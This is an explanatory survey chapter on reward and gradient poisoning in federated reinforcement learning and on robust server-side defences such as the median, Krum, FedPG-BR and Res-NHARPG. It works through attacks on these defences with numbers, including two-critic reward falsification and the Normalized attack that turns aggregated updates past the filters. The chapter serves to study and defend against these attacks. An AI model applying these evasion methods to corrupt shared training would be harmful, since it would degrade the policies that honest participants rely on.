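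In the two-action task, the objective behind a plain policy gradient is the average of log π(a) times the reward. Log π(a) is negative, and much more so for rare actions, so the formula raises every reward and raises those of rare actions most. Suppose the policy chooses A with probability 0.9, and the compromised agent draws nine As and one B. With ε = 1, the reward for each A rises from 1 to 1.05 and the reward for B from 0 to 0.99. The rewards are now almost equal, so the gradient for θ_A falls from 0.09 to 0.005. With ninety As and ten Bs, the same budget is spread over ten times as many rewards and lowers the gradient only to 0.063.

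### A private critic and a public one

If agents share critics, an attacker can also mislead honest agents through the critic it submits. An honest agent with a critic V judges an action by r + γV(s′) − V(s), so a bad critic can make it misjudge actions even if its own rewards are all true. Suppose going left leads to a state worth 10 and going right to a state worth 6. If one of four agents submits a critic that rates these states 0 and 20, the averaged critic rates them 7.5 and 9.5, and all the agents prefer to go right.

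The honest agents' own experience will eventually correct the critic. But in Ma and colleagues' system, each agent updates its policy before its critic, so the first step of every round relies on the corrupted estimates. Xie and Song recommend an update order with the same weakness when agents' environments differ. A federation that averages only policies avoids this problem.

The attacker still needs estimates based on the true rewards to tell which outcomes are really good. In the attack by Ma and colleagues, it therefore trains two critics. The private critic learns from the true rewards, stays with the agent, and carries over from one round to the next. The public critic starts each round as a copy of the server's critic, learns from the false rewards, and is sent back to the server. In each local step, the attacker runs the policy, uses the private critic to compute the true objective,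 and falsifies the rewards. It then updates its policy using the false rewards and the public critic.

Ma and colleagues found that this attack on PPO, which uses two critics, did more damage than a version that used a single critic for both purposes. Their formulas don't fully explain why. The estimate r + γV(s′) − V(s) rises by 1 for each extra unit of reward, whatever V is. The attack therefore lowers every reward by the same amount with either critic, as long as the policy is still the one that produced the trajectories. Many PPO programs rescale these estimates within each batch, which would make the choice of critic matter again.

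### What the theorem proves

Ma and colleagues also prove that the attack lowers the shared objective. They compare the server's policy after a single round with and without tampering, and assume that all earlier rounds were honest. Each agent takes one local step, and the server uses a plain average. The shared objective must also depend smoothly on the poisoned rewards, with a constant L that limits how sharply it curves. The attack then costs the federation at least

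ελB/N − ε²L/2

where λ is the learning rate and B measures how much harm a tiny change of rewards in the attack's direction does. The loss is certain if ε is below 2λB/(NL). Doubling the number of agents halves this limit and quarters the largest loss that the theorem can guarantee.

Ma and colleagues summarise the result as a loss that grows with the square of the attack budget. Here the budget is the most the attacker may use, not the amount actually used. For a given budget, the guaranteed loss rises until the attacker uses half of it, then falls, reaching zero when the attacker uses all of it.

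The theorem requires B to be positive, which assumes that a very small amount of the attack does harm. This isn't always true. Suppose the attacker sets J to the ordinary return, which the paper gives as an example of a suitable objective. In the two-action task with four draws and ε = 1, the formula then lowers every reward by 0.5. An agent that drew AABB still reports 0.25, and one that drew ABBB reports 0.25 instead of 0.125. The subtracted 0.5 acts as a baseline that removes the noise from the gradient, so the attack improves training.

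The paper derives B = c(1 + λc) for a simplified case with one parameter, one reward and identical environments, where c is the curvature of the return and λ is the learning rate. B is positive if the return curves upwards, or if it curves downwards so sharply that c is below −1/λ. Near the best policy the return curves downwards, so at the learning rate of 0.001 used in the experiments, B would be positive only if c were below −1,000. Even where B is positive, the theorem shows only that the policy is worse than it would have been without the attack, and it may still be better than it was a round earlier.

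### How large a federation one agent can poison

Ma and colleagues ran full training runs on six simulated tasks: CartPole, LunarLander, HalfCheetah, InvertedPendulum (another pole-balancing task), and Hopper and Walker2d, in which robots learn to hop and walk. Agents trained with PPO or VPG, a plain policy gradient method. Each run had 200 rounds of five local steps, although the 2023 version gives 50. They tested the shared policy on 100 episodes after every round and averaged the results over five random seeds.

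With ε = 1 and VPG, a single attacker could poison a federation of up to four agents, including itself, on CartPole and Hopper, and up to three on InvertedPendulum and Walker2d. With PPO, the limit was three on InvertedPendulum and four on the other tasks shown, and the damage appeared earlier in training. The attacker therefore had to make up a quarter to a third of the federation. The proportion of attackers mattered more than their number, since on CartPole with VPG a fixed proportion kept succeeding as the federation grew from 4 agents to 100.

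Ma and colleagues report these results as learning curves and don't say how large a gap counts as success. Their 2023 version describes a very clear gap on CartPole but a less clear one on InvertedPendulum. A gap after 200 rounds could also mean that the agents were learning more slowly and might still reach a good policy.

The random-tampering baseline subtracts a random amount between 0 and ε from every reward. Over a 300-step episode, these changes add up to a distance of about 10, which is ten times the main attack's budget. Random tampering still usually did less damage, which makes the comparison more convincing than it first appears. The other baseline, a federated version of Sun and colleagues' VA2C-P attack, has to restart its critic in every round and has only a few local steps to retrain it. Under PPO, both baselines left rewards close to those of honest training.

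With ε = 100, one attacker could damage a VPG federation of 100 agents. The term ελB/N in the theorem suggests this, because a hundredfold larger budget offsets a hundredfold dilution. But spread evenly over 300 steps, this budget changes each reward by 5.8, and the true reward in CartPole is 1 per step, so anyone who inspected the record would notice. Ma and colleagues justify the budget partly by the attacker's wish to avoid detection, but the server never sees the rewards, so a limit makes more sense for an outsider tampering with someone else's device than for an owner tampering with their own.

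In the targeted tests, the attacker wanted the policy to always take a single action in each task: push the cart one way in CartPole, fire no engine in LunarLander, push with full force in InvertedPendulum, and apply no force to any of HalfCheetah's six joints. The attack moved the shared policy towards the target in all four tasks. But each of these targets ruins performance, so the tests don't show whether an attacker could plant a policy that performs almost normally, such as one that starts every boiler an hour early.

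### Weighting agents by their policies' performance

Ma and colleagues tested the defence mentioned in the previous section, in which the server itself runs each policy, here for ten episodes, and weights it in proportion to its average reward. If two policies score 180 and 20, their weights are 0.9 and 0.1. If they score 180 and 120, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, so a moderately bad policy keeps much of its influence.

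The test federation had two agents, one of them malicious. The defence failed on HalfCheetah. It reduced the damage on CartPole, Hopper and Walker2d, though Ma and colleagues note in the 2023 version that a significant gap to honest training remained.

The formula may have caused the failure, which Ma and colleagues link to the difficulty of the task. CartPole, Hopper and Walker2d give a reward for every step the pole or robot stays up, so scores are usually positive. HalfCheetah rewards speed and penalizes effort, and untrained policies often score below zero. If the honest policy scores 150 and the malicious one −100, the weights are 3 and −2. The server then triples the honest parameters and subtracts twice the malicious ones, which is unlikely to give a sensible policy.

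In actor-critic training, the server tests only the policies but applies the resulting weights to the critics too. An attacker could therefore submit a good policy with a false critic and get a high weight for both. The 2023 version reports the defence only for VPG, which has no critic.

### One learner or many

If someone swaps the rewards of a lone learner in the two-action task, it learns to choose B. In a federation where f of N agents have swapped rewards, the mean of the exact gradients at the start is

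0.25 × (N − 2f)/N

The sign changes only if more than half of the agents are compromised. With one in four compromised, ten steps of size 1 raise the probability of A to 0.87 instead of 0.94.

This dilution depends on the false rewards staying between 0 and 1. Rangi, Xu and Tran-Thanh (2022), in *Understanding The Limits Of Poisoning Attacks In Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, found that an attacker who changes only a single learner's rewards has no guarantee of success if rewards are bounded. The attack may still succeed, as the swapped rewards do. In a federation, a bound limits how many honest gradients one poisoned agent can cancel, but only if the attacker can't alter the program that enforces it.

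Federation also hinders the attacker because the compromised agent has to return to the shared policy at the start of every round, which undoes most of what the false rewards taught it. But the attacker always knows the current policy, whereas the weakest attacker that Sun and colleagues consider has to guess a lone learner's policy from its behaviour. Even so, attacks on single learners have continued to improve. Xu and Singh (2025), in *Universal Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, steered several modern algorithms to chosen policies with limited attack budgets.

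Repeated rounds can compound the damage, because honest agents collect their next trajectories with the poisoned policy. These agents still receive true rewards, so they can correct the policy unless it has almost stopped trying the good actions. The timing of the attack may also matter. Zheng and Chen found that the damage depends on which states the attacker chooses to interfere in, although their attack alters updates instead of rewards.

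No server can remove the effect of false rewards completely. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories*, proved this for a task with one state and one action, even if the server sees every raw reward. The average of T honest rewards is typically off by R/√T, where R is their standard deviation. Malicious agents can hide a shift of about that size in the noise. If they make up a share f/N of the federation, the resulting error in the Q-value is of the order of

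(f/N) × R / ((1 − γ)√T)

With 10% malicious agents, R = 1 and γ = 0.9, that is roughly 0.1 for 100 rewards per agent and 0.01 for 10,000.

Maity and Mitra's algorithm uses a robust aggregation rule and comes close to this limit. In simulations with 25 malicious agents, its error fell as the federation grew from 100 agents to 1,000. Noise in the honest agents' data adds an error proportional to 1/√(NT). Ignoring constants, the attackers cause more error than this noise once their number, f, exceeds √N, which is ten in a federation of 100.

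## Filters and robust averages at the server

A server that takes the median of the agents' gradients withstands the attack that stopped the two-action policy from learning. The honest agents sent 0.375, 0.125 and 0.25 for θ_A, and the attacker sent −0.75. The mean of these four values is 0, but the median, halfway between the two middle values, is 0.1875, which is three quarters of the true gradient of 0.25. The median would be the same if the attacker sent −1,000.

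### Six robust rules on one example

Ganesh and colleagues compare six robust aggregation rules from ordinary machine learning. The table shows the value each rule returns for θ_A when the attacker sends −0.75 and when it sends 0.01.

| Rule | What the server does | Attacker sends −0.75 | Attacker sends 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Averages everything | 0 | 0.19 |
| Median | Takes the middle value | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
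| Trimmed mean | Drops the f highest and f lowest values and averages the rest | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Geometric median | Finds the point with the smallest total distance to all messages | 0.125 to 0.25 (a tie) | 0.125 to 0.25 (a tie) |
| Krum | Picks the message with the smallest sum of squared distances to its N − f − 1 nearest neighbours | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Minimum diameter averaging | Averages the N − f messages that lie closest together | 0.25 | 0.13 |
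| Mean around the median | Averages the N − f values nearest the median | 0.25 | 0.13 |

All six rules can handle an attacker's message of −0.75, but the less conspicuous 0.01 does more damage to three of them. Minimum diameter averaging takes the mean of the three messages with the smallest spread. The honest three span 0.25, but 0.01, 0.125 and 0.25 span only 0.24, so the rule keeps the attacker's message and drops the honest 0.375. It then returns about half the true gradient, which is worse than the plain average.

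The median, the trimmed mean and the mean around the median treat each parameter in a message separately, while the other three robust rules compare whole messages. The difference matters if agents have learned about different things. If three honest agents send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the median of each parameter is 0, so the combined message contains nothing that the agents learned. The geometric median is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), the same as the plain average.

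The median and the geometric median don't require the operator to know how many agents are malicious. The other rules need at least an upper limit on this number, f, and their guarantees weaken as the operator raises that limit to be safe.

### How noise gives an attacker room

The server has no good reason to reject 0.01, since an honest agent that draws no As reports 0. If each agent drew 400 actions instead of four, the standard deviation of an honest gradient would fall from 0.125 to 0.0125. Nearly all honest gradients would then lie between 0.21 and 0.29, so 0.01 would stand out, and an attacker would have to send a value close to the true gradient to pass as honest.

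Real policy gradients are often much noisier than this, and Fan and colleagues blame that noise for the failure of existing defences against what they call variance-based attacks. The attackers estimate the mean and spread of the honest gradients, then all shift their messages by the same small amount in the same direction. Each message looks ordinary, but the shifts add up, while the honest agents' errors partly cancel.

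Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Robust Federated Q-Learning with Almost No Communication*, describe the same problem in Q-learning. Early in training, honest agents can send very different values because each has seen different random transitions. Maity and Mitra therefore have each agent average more experience before sending anything. Fan and colleagues also use averaging, and set their filter's limits according to how much noise should remain afterward.

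### The FedPG-BR filter

FedPG-BR (federated policy gradient with Byzantine resilience), which Fan and colleagues published in 2021, assumes that the gradient from any single trajectory lies within a distance σ of the true one, so gradients from two honest agents are never more than 2σ apart. In the two-action task, each draw gives a gradient of either 0.5 or 0 for θ_A, so σ is 0.25.

Given a radius r, the server filters the gradients in three steps:

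1. It makes a list of candidates, which are the gradients that have more than half of all gradients within r (each counts itself).
2. It averages the candidates and takes the candidate nearest to that average as the centre.
3. It keeps every gradient within r of the centre and averages those.

The server starts with a narrow radius, equal to the bound given earlier on the distance between any two honest gradients. This bound holds for all honest gradients with probability at least 1 − δ and shrinks as the number of trajectories per agent, B, grows. If fewer than N − f gradients remain after filtering, the server starts again with a wide radius of 2σ.

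At the wide radius, which is 0.5 in the two-action task, the filter removes an attacker's gradient of −0.75 and returns exactly 0.25. But a malicious gradient of −0.25 is within 0.5 of two honest gradients. Counting itself, it has three of the four gradients in range, so it becomes a candidate and the filter keeps it. The server then returns 0.125, half the true gradient.

A false gradient can't become a candidate if it is more than 3σ from the true gradient. A candidate must have more than half of all gradients within 2σ of it, and more than half of the agents are honest, so at least one of those nearby gradients comes from an honest agent. That gradient is within σ of the true one, so the candidate is within 3σ of the true one.

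Fan and colleagues claim that the same 3σ limit holds for every gradient that survives, and that the filter never removes an honest agent. Both claims require the centre to be within σ of the truth, which it isn't always. Suppose ten agents send gradients, measured in units of σ, and the true gradient is 0. Six honest agents send 1 and one sends −1, while three attackers send 3, 3 and 1.2. All ten are candidates at the wide radius. Their average is 1.22, so an attacker's 1.2 becomes the centre. The filter keeps all three attackers and removes the honest agent at −1, which is 2.2 from the centre.

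Starting with the narrow radius doesn't prevent the removal. At 0.76σ, which is typical of one of the paper's experiments, the filter keeps the six honest agents at 1 and the attacker at 1.2. The server checks only the number of survivors, so it accepts these seven, exactly N − f, even though the attacker has taken an honest agent's place.

The attackers' influence is still limited. The centre is always a candidate, so it lies within 3σ of the true gradient, and every gradient that passes the filter lies within 5σ of the true gradient. An earlier filter by Khanduri and colleagues, which FedPG-BR adapts, keeps everything within 4σ of its centre. This retains every honest agent but admits false gradients up to 7σ from the true one.

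### The server's own steps

After filtering, the server takes several training steps using trajectories from its own copy of the environment, the feature that Ganesh and colleagues object to. The number of steps is random. In the CartPole experiments it averages about four, with four trajectories each. Each step follows

v = μ + (1/b) Σⱼ [g(τⱼ|θ) − w(τⱼ) g(τⱼ|θ₀)]

Here μ is the filtered average, b is the number of new trajectories, g is the gradient from one trajectory, θ₀ is the policy at the start of the round and θ is the current one. The importance weight w corrects for sampling the trajectories from θ instead of θ₀. In the first step the two policies are the same, so the bracket is zero and the server follows μ. Later steps add an estimate of how the gradient has changed since the start of the round.

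This lets the server take several steps for each exchange with the agents, but it doesn't correct the filter's mistakes. On average, v equals the true gradient at the current policy plus any error in μ, so if the filter has accepted a false gradient, the resulting error affects every step of the round.

The operator also has to choose σ and δ. The experiments used σ = 0.06 for CartPole, 0.07 for LunarLander and 0.9 for HalfCheetah, and Fan and colleagues write that the server can estimate σ. But a sample of trajectories shows the typical spread, while the assumption concerns the worst trajectory under any policy. The convergence theorem requires δ to be at most 1/(5NB), or about 0.0004 for ten agents with 48 trajectories each. The experiments used 0.6, which the theorem doesn't cover. The larger δ makes the filter stricter by reducing the narrow radius from 1.34σ to 0.76σ.

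### Ten agents, three of them Byzantine

Fan and colleagues tested four kinds of misbehaviour on all three tasks, with three Byzantine agents out of ten, and a fifth that comes from earlier research:

- Random noise: the agents send random vectors.
- Random actions: they ignore the shared policy and act at random, then compute a gradient from the results.
- Reversed gradients: they multiply the correct gradient by −2.5.
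- Collusion by agents that know the filter.
- The variance attack, in which they all shift their messages slightly away from the mean.

The comparison methods, a plain policy gradient and SVRPG, both used a plain average at the server. With three Byzantine agents, these federations did worse than a single agent training alone. Reversed gradients stopped them from learning on CartPole and LunarLander, and random actions did so on all three tasks. The factor of −2.5 is just large enough to reverse a plain average, since three attackers contribute −7.5 against seven correct gradients, leaving a sum of −0.5. FedPG-BR did about as well under the first three attacks as with ten honest agents.

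The colluders average their own honest gradients to estimate the true gradient. They estimate σ as half the largest distance between any two of their gradients, then all send the average plus 3σ. Under this attack, FedPG-BR did only slightly worse than with ten honest agents and far better than a lone agent.

This evidence is weaker than it seems because the paper's formula gives no direction for the shift. If the attackers add 3σ to every parameter, the total shift for CartPole's network of roughly 390 parameters is about 59σ, which the filter can easily remove. An attacker that understood the filter would also aim its shift against the true gradient.

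In the variance attack, each of the three attackers moved 0.18 standard deviations from the mean, which shifts a plain average of ten agents by only 0.054 standard deviations. This distance follows from the numbers of agents, since about three of the seven honest values should lie farther out on the same side and form a majority with the three attackers. FedPG-BR lost almost no performance under this attack, but Fang and colleagues have since designed attacks that defeat it.

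### Res-NHARPG: carrying the average from round to round

FedPG-BR's agents compute a new gradient from scratch in every round. In the method that Ganesh and colleagues published in 2024, Res-NHARPG, each agent keeps a running estimate instead:

dₜ = (1 − 1/t)(dₜ₋₁ + cₜ) + (1/t)gₜ

Here gₜ is the gradient from a new trajectory in round t, and cₜ corrects for the change in the true gradient between the previous policy and the current one. To compute cₜ, the agent picks a random policy on the line between the two, runs it for one trajectory, and measures how the gradient changes along that line. This uses second derivatives of the objective (the Hessian, which is the H in the name), but the agent doesn't need to store the full matrix. The method also needs no importance weights, so the proof doesn't have to assume that their variance is bounded.

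The error in dₜ is an average of t separate errors, so after 100 rounds the noise is about a tenth of its level in the first round. Honest agents' messages therefore get closer together as training goes on, and attackers must send messages closer to the honest ones to avoid detection. But because dₜ averages over past rounds, an honest agent whose sensor fails for one round keeps part of that error in all its later messages. This fits the paper's assumption that the same agents are honest for the whole run.

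The server combines the estimates with a rule F that must be a resilient average. For any N messages and any group of N − f of them, the result must satisfy

‖F(x₁, …, x_N) − x̄‖ ≤ λ × (the largest distance between two members of the group)

where x̄ is the group's mean. The server doesn't know which group is the honest one, so the condition has to hold for all of them. A smaller λ means a better rule. For minimum diameter averaging, λ = 2f/(N − f), or ⅔ with one attacker among four agents. When the attacker sent 0.01, the rule missed the honest mean by 0.12, about half of the honest agents' spread of 0.25 and so within the limit.

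Finally, the server takes a step of fixed length in the direction of the result:

θ ← θ + ηₜ d/‖d‖

The step length ηₜ shrinks roughly as 1/t whatever the agents send, so attackers can change only the step's direction. In the two-action task, every gradient raises one parameter and lowers the other by the same amount. A median of 0.1875 and a correct value of 0.25 therefore produce the same step, and an attack has no effect unless it reverses the sign. Normalisation alone is not a defence, because a single very large message can still determine the direction of a plain average.

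### A guarantee about the return

Fan and colleagues prove that training reaches a point where the gradient is small, which may be a poor local optimum. Ganesh and colleagues bound the difference between the learned policy's return and the best possible one. After T rounds, it is at most

√ε_bias/(1 − γ) + a term of order √(log T/(NT)) + a term of order λ√((log N + log T)/T)

The last two terms vanish as training continues, but the first remains. Its ε_bias measures how far the chosen type of policy falls short of representing what it needs to. It is zero for a softmax table and, according to earlier research, very small for large neural networks. Dividing by 1 − γ magnifies the first term, so at γ = 0.99 even an ε_bias of 0.0001 allows a permanent shortfall of 1.

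Besides limits on noise and on how sharply the policy can change, this stronger guarantee needs the stronger assumption that every possible change to the parameters alters the policy's behaviour by some minimum amount. The softmax in the two-action task violates this assumption, since adding 1 to both θ_A and θ_B leaves the probabilities unchanged. Many neural networks also violate it. In a network with ReLU units, for example, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it doesn't change the output. Ganesh and colleagues note that the assumption is common in the theory of policy gradients and holds for some simpler policies, such as certain Gaussian ones.

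The main experiments again had three Byzantine agents out of ten, which sent random noise, took random actions or reversed their gradients. Each setting ran with five random seeds. On CartPole, all six robust rules reached the maximum return of 500 within 1,000 trajectories. On InvertedPendulum, all six beat the plain average, but only minimum diameter averaging reached the maximum of 1,000 under every attack. Random actions were the hardest to handle, because the agents taking them still compute their gradients correctly and their messages don't look obviously wrong.

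Further tests used four harder robot tasks with random noise and minimum diameter averaging. On the double-pendulum task, the best score was above 9,000, while the versions with a plain average stayed below 500. No test included attackers that knew the aggregation rule or compared Res-NHARPG with FedPG-BR.

### How much a federation with attackers still gains

Both papers derive how many trajectories each agent needs. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of attackers and the size of the federation enter through these factors:

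- FedPG-BR: N^(−2/3) + (f/N)^(4/3)
- Res-NHARPG with the best rules: (1/N)(1 + f²/N)

A lone honest agent has a factor of 1 in both cases.

| Agents | Attackers | FedPG-BR | Res-NHARPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.004 | 0.0002 |
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 0.20 | 0.09 |

The columns show how each method scales but not which needs fewer trajectories, because FedPG-BR is designed to reach a small gradient and Res-NHARPG a return close to the best. The factors also omit constants, which may be large.

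When 30% of the agents are attackers, going from 100 to 10,000 agents barely helps, because FedPG-BR's factor can't fall below 0.20 and Res-NHARPG's can't fall below 0.09, however many agents join. Res-NHARPG keeps its linear speedup only if the number of attackers, f, grows no faster than the square root of the number of agents, √N, which allows 10 attackers among 100 agents and 100 among 10,000. FedPG-BR has no linear speedup even without attackers.

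Ganesh and colleagues argue that no method can improve on their factor, because a known lower bound for ordinary distributed optimisation has the same form. They acknowledge that the problems used to prove that bound may not satisfy their own assumptions.

The paper lists minimum diameter averaging, the trimmed mean and the mean around the median as optimal. But minimum diameter averaging has to search through groups of agents, which is an NP-hard problem. With ten agents and three attackers there are only 120 groups to check, but with 100 agents and 30 attackers there are about 3 × 10²⁵.

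The other two rules take as little computation as a plain average, but their bounds multiply the attackers' part by an extra factor, the smaller of the number of parameters and 4(N − f). For a neural network and ten agents with three attackers, this extra factor is 28, and the trimmed mean's factor becomes about 2.6 instead of 0.19, which is worse than a lone agent's factor of 1. These rules are optimal only if the number of parameters stays fixed while the number of agents grows far beyond it. However, the bound is an upper limit, and the trimmed mean did well in the CartPole test.

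### Larger batches in Q-learning

In most federated Q-learning, each agent updates its own Q-table many times between exchanges, and the tables drift apart. Maity and Mitra prevent this drift by having all agents keep the server's table fixed for a whole epoch. For each state and action, an agent averages the target r + γ max Q(s′,a′) over every sample it has collected, then sends the averages to the server. The server combines them with a robust rule and updates the table once.

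Their first version used the median of means. The server divides the agents into groups, averages each group and takes the median of those averages. Three attackers among 30 agents can corrupt at most three of ten groups. The error caused by attackers was proportional to √(f/N). In the later *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories*, Maity and Mitra switched to a trimmed mean and reduced this to f/N, ignoring logarithmic factors. If 1% of agents are attackers, the factor falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The required number of samples then depends on N and f in much the same way as for Res-NHARPG. It also depends on how often agents visit the rarest state-action pair. If that pair comes up half as often, each agent needs about twice as many samples. Larger tables generally need more samples because their rarest pair comes up less often.

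The number of exchanges grows only logarithmically with NT. In an experiment with a fixed supply of samples, about 40 rounds worked best. Fewer rounds gave the table too few updates, and more rounds made each batch too small and noisy.

The tests used 2,000 agents in a grid world with 100 states and 50 actions. Under a plain average, two corrupted agents were enough to make the table useless. With the robust rule, 20 corrupted agents left an error of only about 0.01. Four kinds of attack, ranging from very large outliers to a shift of one standard deviation, had nearly the same effect, but they used only five of the 2,000 agents.

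The theorem doesn't apply to small federations. For a table of this size, with 10,000 samples per agent and a 99% probability of success, it requires at least 51 agents.

### When a filter removes honest agents

FedPG-BR and Res-NHARPG both assume that all agents have identical copies of one environment, and leave different environments to future work. This assumption lets the server treat a large distance between messages as a sign of an attack. *Beyond Easy Clients* points out that in federated reinforcement learning, differences between agents arise from the environments themselves, so collecting more trajectories doesn't remove them.

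Suppose the earlier heating example has ten honest buildings, seven with light walls and three with stone. Starting the boiler late gives a return of 10 in a light building and −20 in a stone one. Starting early gives −20 in a light building and 10 in a stone one, and starting in between gives 2 in both. The mean return is 1 for late, −11 for early and 2 for in between, so starting in between is the best shared policy.

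At the start of training, the light and stone buildings send nearly opposite gradients. If the operator expects up to three attackers, all six robust rules return exactly the light buildings' gradient, and the shared policy learns to start late. Each light building then gets 10 and each stone building gets −20.

FedPG-BR would make the same mistake. In this task σ is about 9.4, and the two types of gradient are 14.1 apart. The wide radius of 18.9 would keep the stone buildings, but with 48 trajectories per agent and the δ used in the experiments, the narrow radius is only 7.2. The seven light buildings pass the narrow filter, and because seven is the required number, the server rejects the stone buildings without trying the wide radius. Larger batches help the filter expose attackers, but they also make it more likely to reject unusual honest agents, because they shrink the narrow radius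 without changing the distance between the two types of gradient.

No rule that uses only these gradients can always choose the best policy. Suppose the three stone buildings don't exist and three attackers are imitating them. The server receives the same ten gradients, but the best policy for the seven honest agents is now to start late, which earns them 10 each instead of the 2 they get from the compromise. Switching to a rule that follows the majority would fix this case but fail when the stone buildings are real. To tell the two cases apart, the server needs other information, such as a record of what each building is made of.

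A recent method by Maity and Mitra avoids part of this problem by allowing agents to visit different parts of the same environment. If only some controllers ever experience frost, the server applies the trimmed mean for frosty states to those controllers alone, so the others' missing data doesn't affect the result. Honest agents must then be a majority in every such group. If five of 100 controllers experience frost and three of those are malicious, the attackers control the frost values with 3% of the federation. The server also has to know which controllers really experience frost, since an attacker would gain by falsely claiming to. Where two agents visit the same state, their environments must still respond and reward them in the same way.

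*Byzantine-Resilient Federated Multi-Agent Optimization Framework for Cyber-Secure Interconnected Microgrids* shares less of the policy. Its power grids have different equipment, so their sets of actions differ. They jointly train only an encoder, the part of the network that turns readings into a compact internal description. The server uses a robust rule to combine the encoder updates, and each grid keeps its own critic and the part that chooses actions. In the heating example, the buildings could share what they learn about weather and still choose their own starting times. But each agent computes its encoder update through its private layers, so honest updates can still differ, and the robust rule may reject an unusual but honest one.

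## Attacks designed against robust aggregation

A robust aggregation rule limits how far attackers can move the combined update in one round. That may not protect the policy over a whole run, because small errors in the same direction add up.

### How small errors add up

Fan and colleagues' filter, FedPG-BR, keeps only gradients within a certain radius of a central one. With 30 agents, 16 trajectories each and the published settings for CartPole, the narrow radius is about 1.5σ. If nine attackers all send the same vector, just inside that radius, they can shift the average of the 30 gradients by up to about 0.46σ. The random error in the average of the 21 honest gradients is typically 0.05σ or less.

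Over 310 rounds, random errors partly cancel and add up to about 1σ, while the attackers' errors all point the same way and add up to about 140σ.

The damage from an attack depends on the size of the honest gradients, which counteract it. In the two-action task, the exact gradient for θ_A is π(A) × (1 − π(A)). Suppose an attack subtracts 0.05 from this gradient in every round. A policy that starts at 50/50 has a gradient of 0.25, so it improves at first, but it stalls when the probability of A reaches 0.947, because the gradient there is 0.05 and the attack cancels it. If the probability of A is ever below 0.053, the attack makes the policy worse in every round from then on.

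Stalling at 0.947 would mean a success rate of 7% in a task that needs the right action 50 times in a row, though it looks harmless in a task with one decision.

A worse policy also leaves the honest agents with less data to learn from. In CartPole, 16 trajectories contain 8,000 states if the policy's return is 500, but 1,600 if it is 100.

Fan and colleagues' convergence theorem doesn't rule out such a stall. Its bound on the squared length of the final gradient includes this term:

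96(f/N)²σ²V / ((1 − f/N)²B), where V = 2 log(2N/δ)

This term doesn't depend on the number of rounds, so longer training can't make it smaller. For ten agents with three attackers and 48 trajectories each, it is at least 7.9σ². Training could therefore stall where the gradient is still about 2.8σ long, nearly three times the largest error a single trajectory can cause. Using 100 times as many trajectories per round would reduce that length to about 0.34σ.

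### The Normalized attack

Let u be the combined update without an attack and v the combined update with one. An earlier method, the Shejwalkar attack, maximises the distance between them, ‖u − v‖. The Normalized attack, which Fang and colleagues published in 2025, first scales both vectors to length 1 and then maximises the distance:

‖ u/‖u‖ − v/‖v‖ ‖

This quantity depends only on the angle between u and v. It is 0 if they point the same way and 2 if they point in opposite directions. Suppose u is (2, 0) and the attackers can produce any of three results:

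| Combined update under attack | Distance from (2, 0) | Normalized measure | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 3 | 0 | Moves the right way, with a longer step |
| (0, 1) | 2.24 | 1.41 | Moves sideways |
| (−0.5, 0) | 2.5 | 2 | Moves the wrong way |

An attacker who maximises distance would choose (5, 0), which may speed up learning, while one who maximises the angle would choose (−0.5, 0). A vector's length matters even less with Adam, the optimiser Fan and colleagues used in their experiments, because Adam rescales each step according to the size of recent gradients.

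A filter that limits how far attackers can shift the update also limits how far they can turn it, but only while the honest update is longer than the largest allowed shift. Suppose the honest update is u = (2, 0) and the filter lets attackers shift it by at most 1. Shifting it straight back gives (1, 0), which still points the right way, and the largest possible turn is 30 degrees, to (1.5, 0.87). If the honest update shrinks to (0.8, 0) later in training, the same shift can reverse it to (−0.2, 0). FedPG-BR's filter radius depends on σ, which stays fixed, so the filter protects the policy least when the honest gradient is small.

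Attackers can't calculate the best false update directly, because a filter that either keeps or drops a message has no useful gradient. Fang and colleagues therefore approximate it in two stages. In the first, the attackers start from u/‖u‖ and add λΔ, where λ is a number and Δ is a vector. Each entry of Δ is 1 or −1, with the opposite sign to the corresponding entry of the agents' average gradient. For example, if u/‖u‖ is (0.96, 0.28), then Δ is (−1, −1), and λ = 0.5 gives (0.46, −0.22). This changes the sign of the smaller entry and turns the vector by 42 degrees.

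The attackers adjust λ by trial and error, applying the server's aggregation rule to see how far the combined update would turn. In the second stage, they adjust the length of the false vector in the same way, and then they all send it. Attackers with full knowledge use every agent's gradient in these trials, while those with partial knowledge estimate u by applying the rule to their own honest gradients.

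This procedure maximises the turn in each round separately. Fang and colleagues expect the resulting drift to leave the policy at a poor local optimum, but they don't analyse the drift mathematically. An attacker might do more damage by planning ahead. Li, Sun and Zheng studied this for ordinary federated learning in *Learning to Attack Federated Learning*. Their attacker uses the server's model updates to build a simulator of the federation, then uses reinforcement learning to work out how to attack it. They conclude that attacks with a long-term goal can break federations even when the server has sophisticated defences. Planning might help the attacker more in federated reinforcement learning, where the attacker also influences what data the honest agents collect later.

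### Results for a single shared policy

Fang and colleagues tested the attack on a federation of 30 agents, nine of them malicious. On CartPole with FedPG-BR, the final return fell from the maximum of 500 to 101.4. With partial knowledge it fell to 242.6, so the attackers could halve the return without seeing any honest agent's gradient. On LunarLander, where a return of 200 or more counts as a successful landing, the return with median aggregation fell from 219.3 to −33.3.

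Of the five attacks in the study, only this one substantially harmed FedPG-BR on all three tasks. Other aggregation rules also failed against simpler attacks. On InvertedPendulum, the trimmed mean reached only 152.7 out of 1,000 when the malicious agents acted at random.

The Normalized attack also worked when it began halfway through training. In another test, Fang and colleagues added random noise to the rewards so that agents received different rewards for the same action. FedPG-BR's return under attack was below 100. This noise is a mild form of heterogeneity compared with two buildings that need opposite policies.

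Fang and colleagues say the older attacks did badly because they ignore the direction of the update. Some evidence for this is that their complete attack was the most effective overall, ahead of a version that keeps both stages but leaves out the scaling to length 1.

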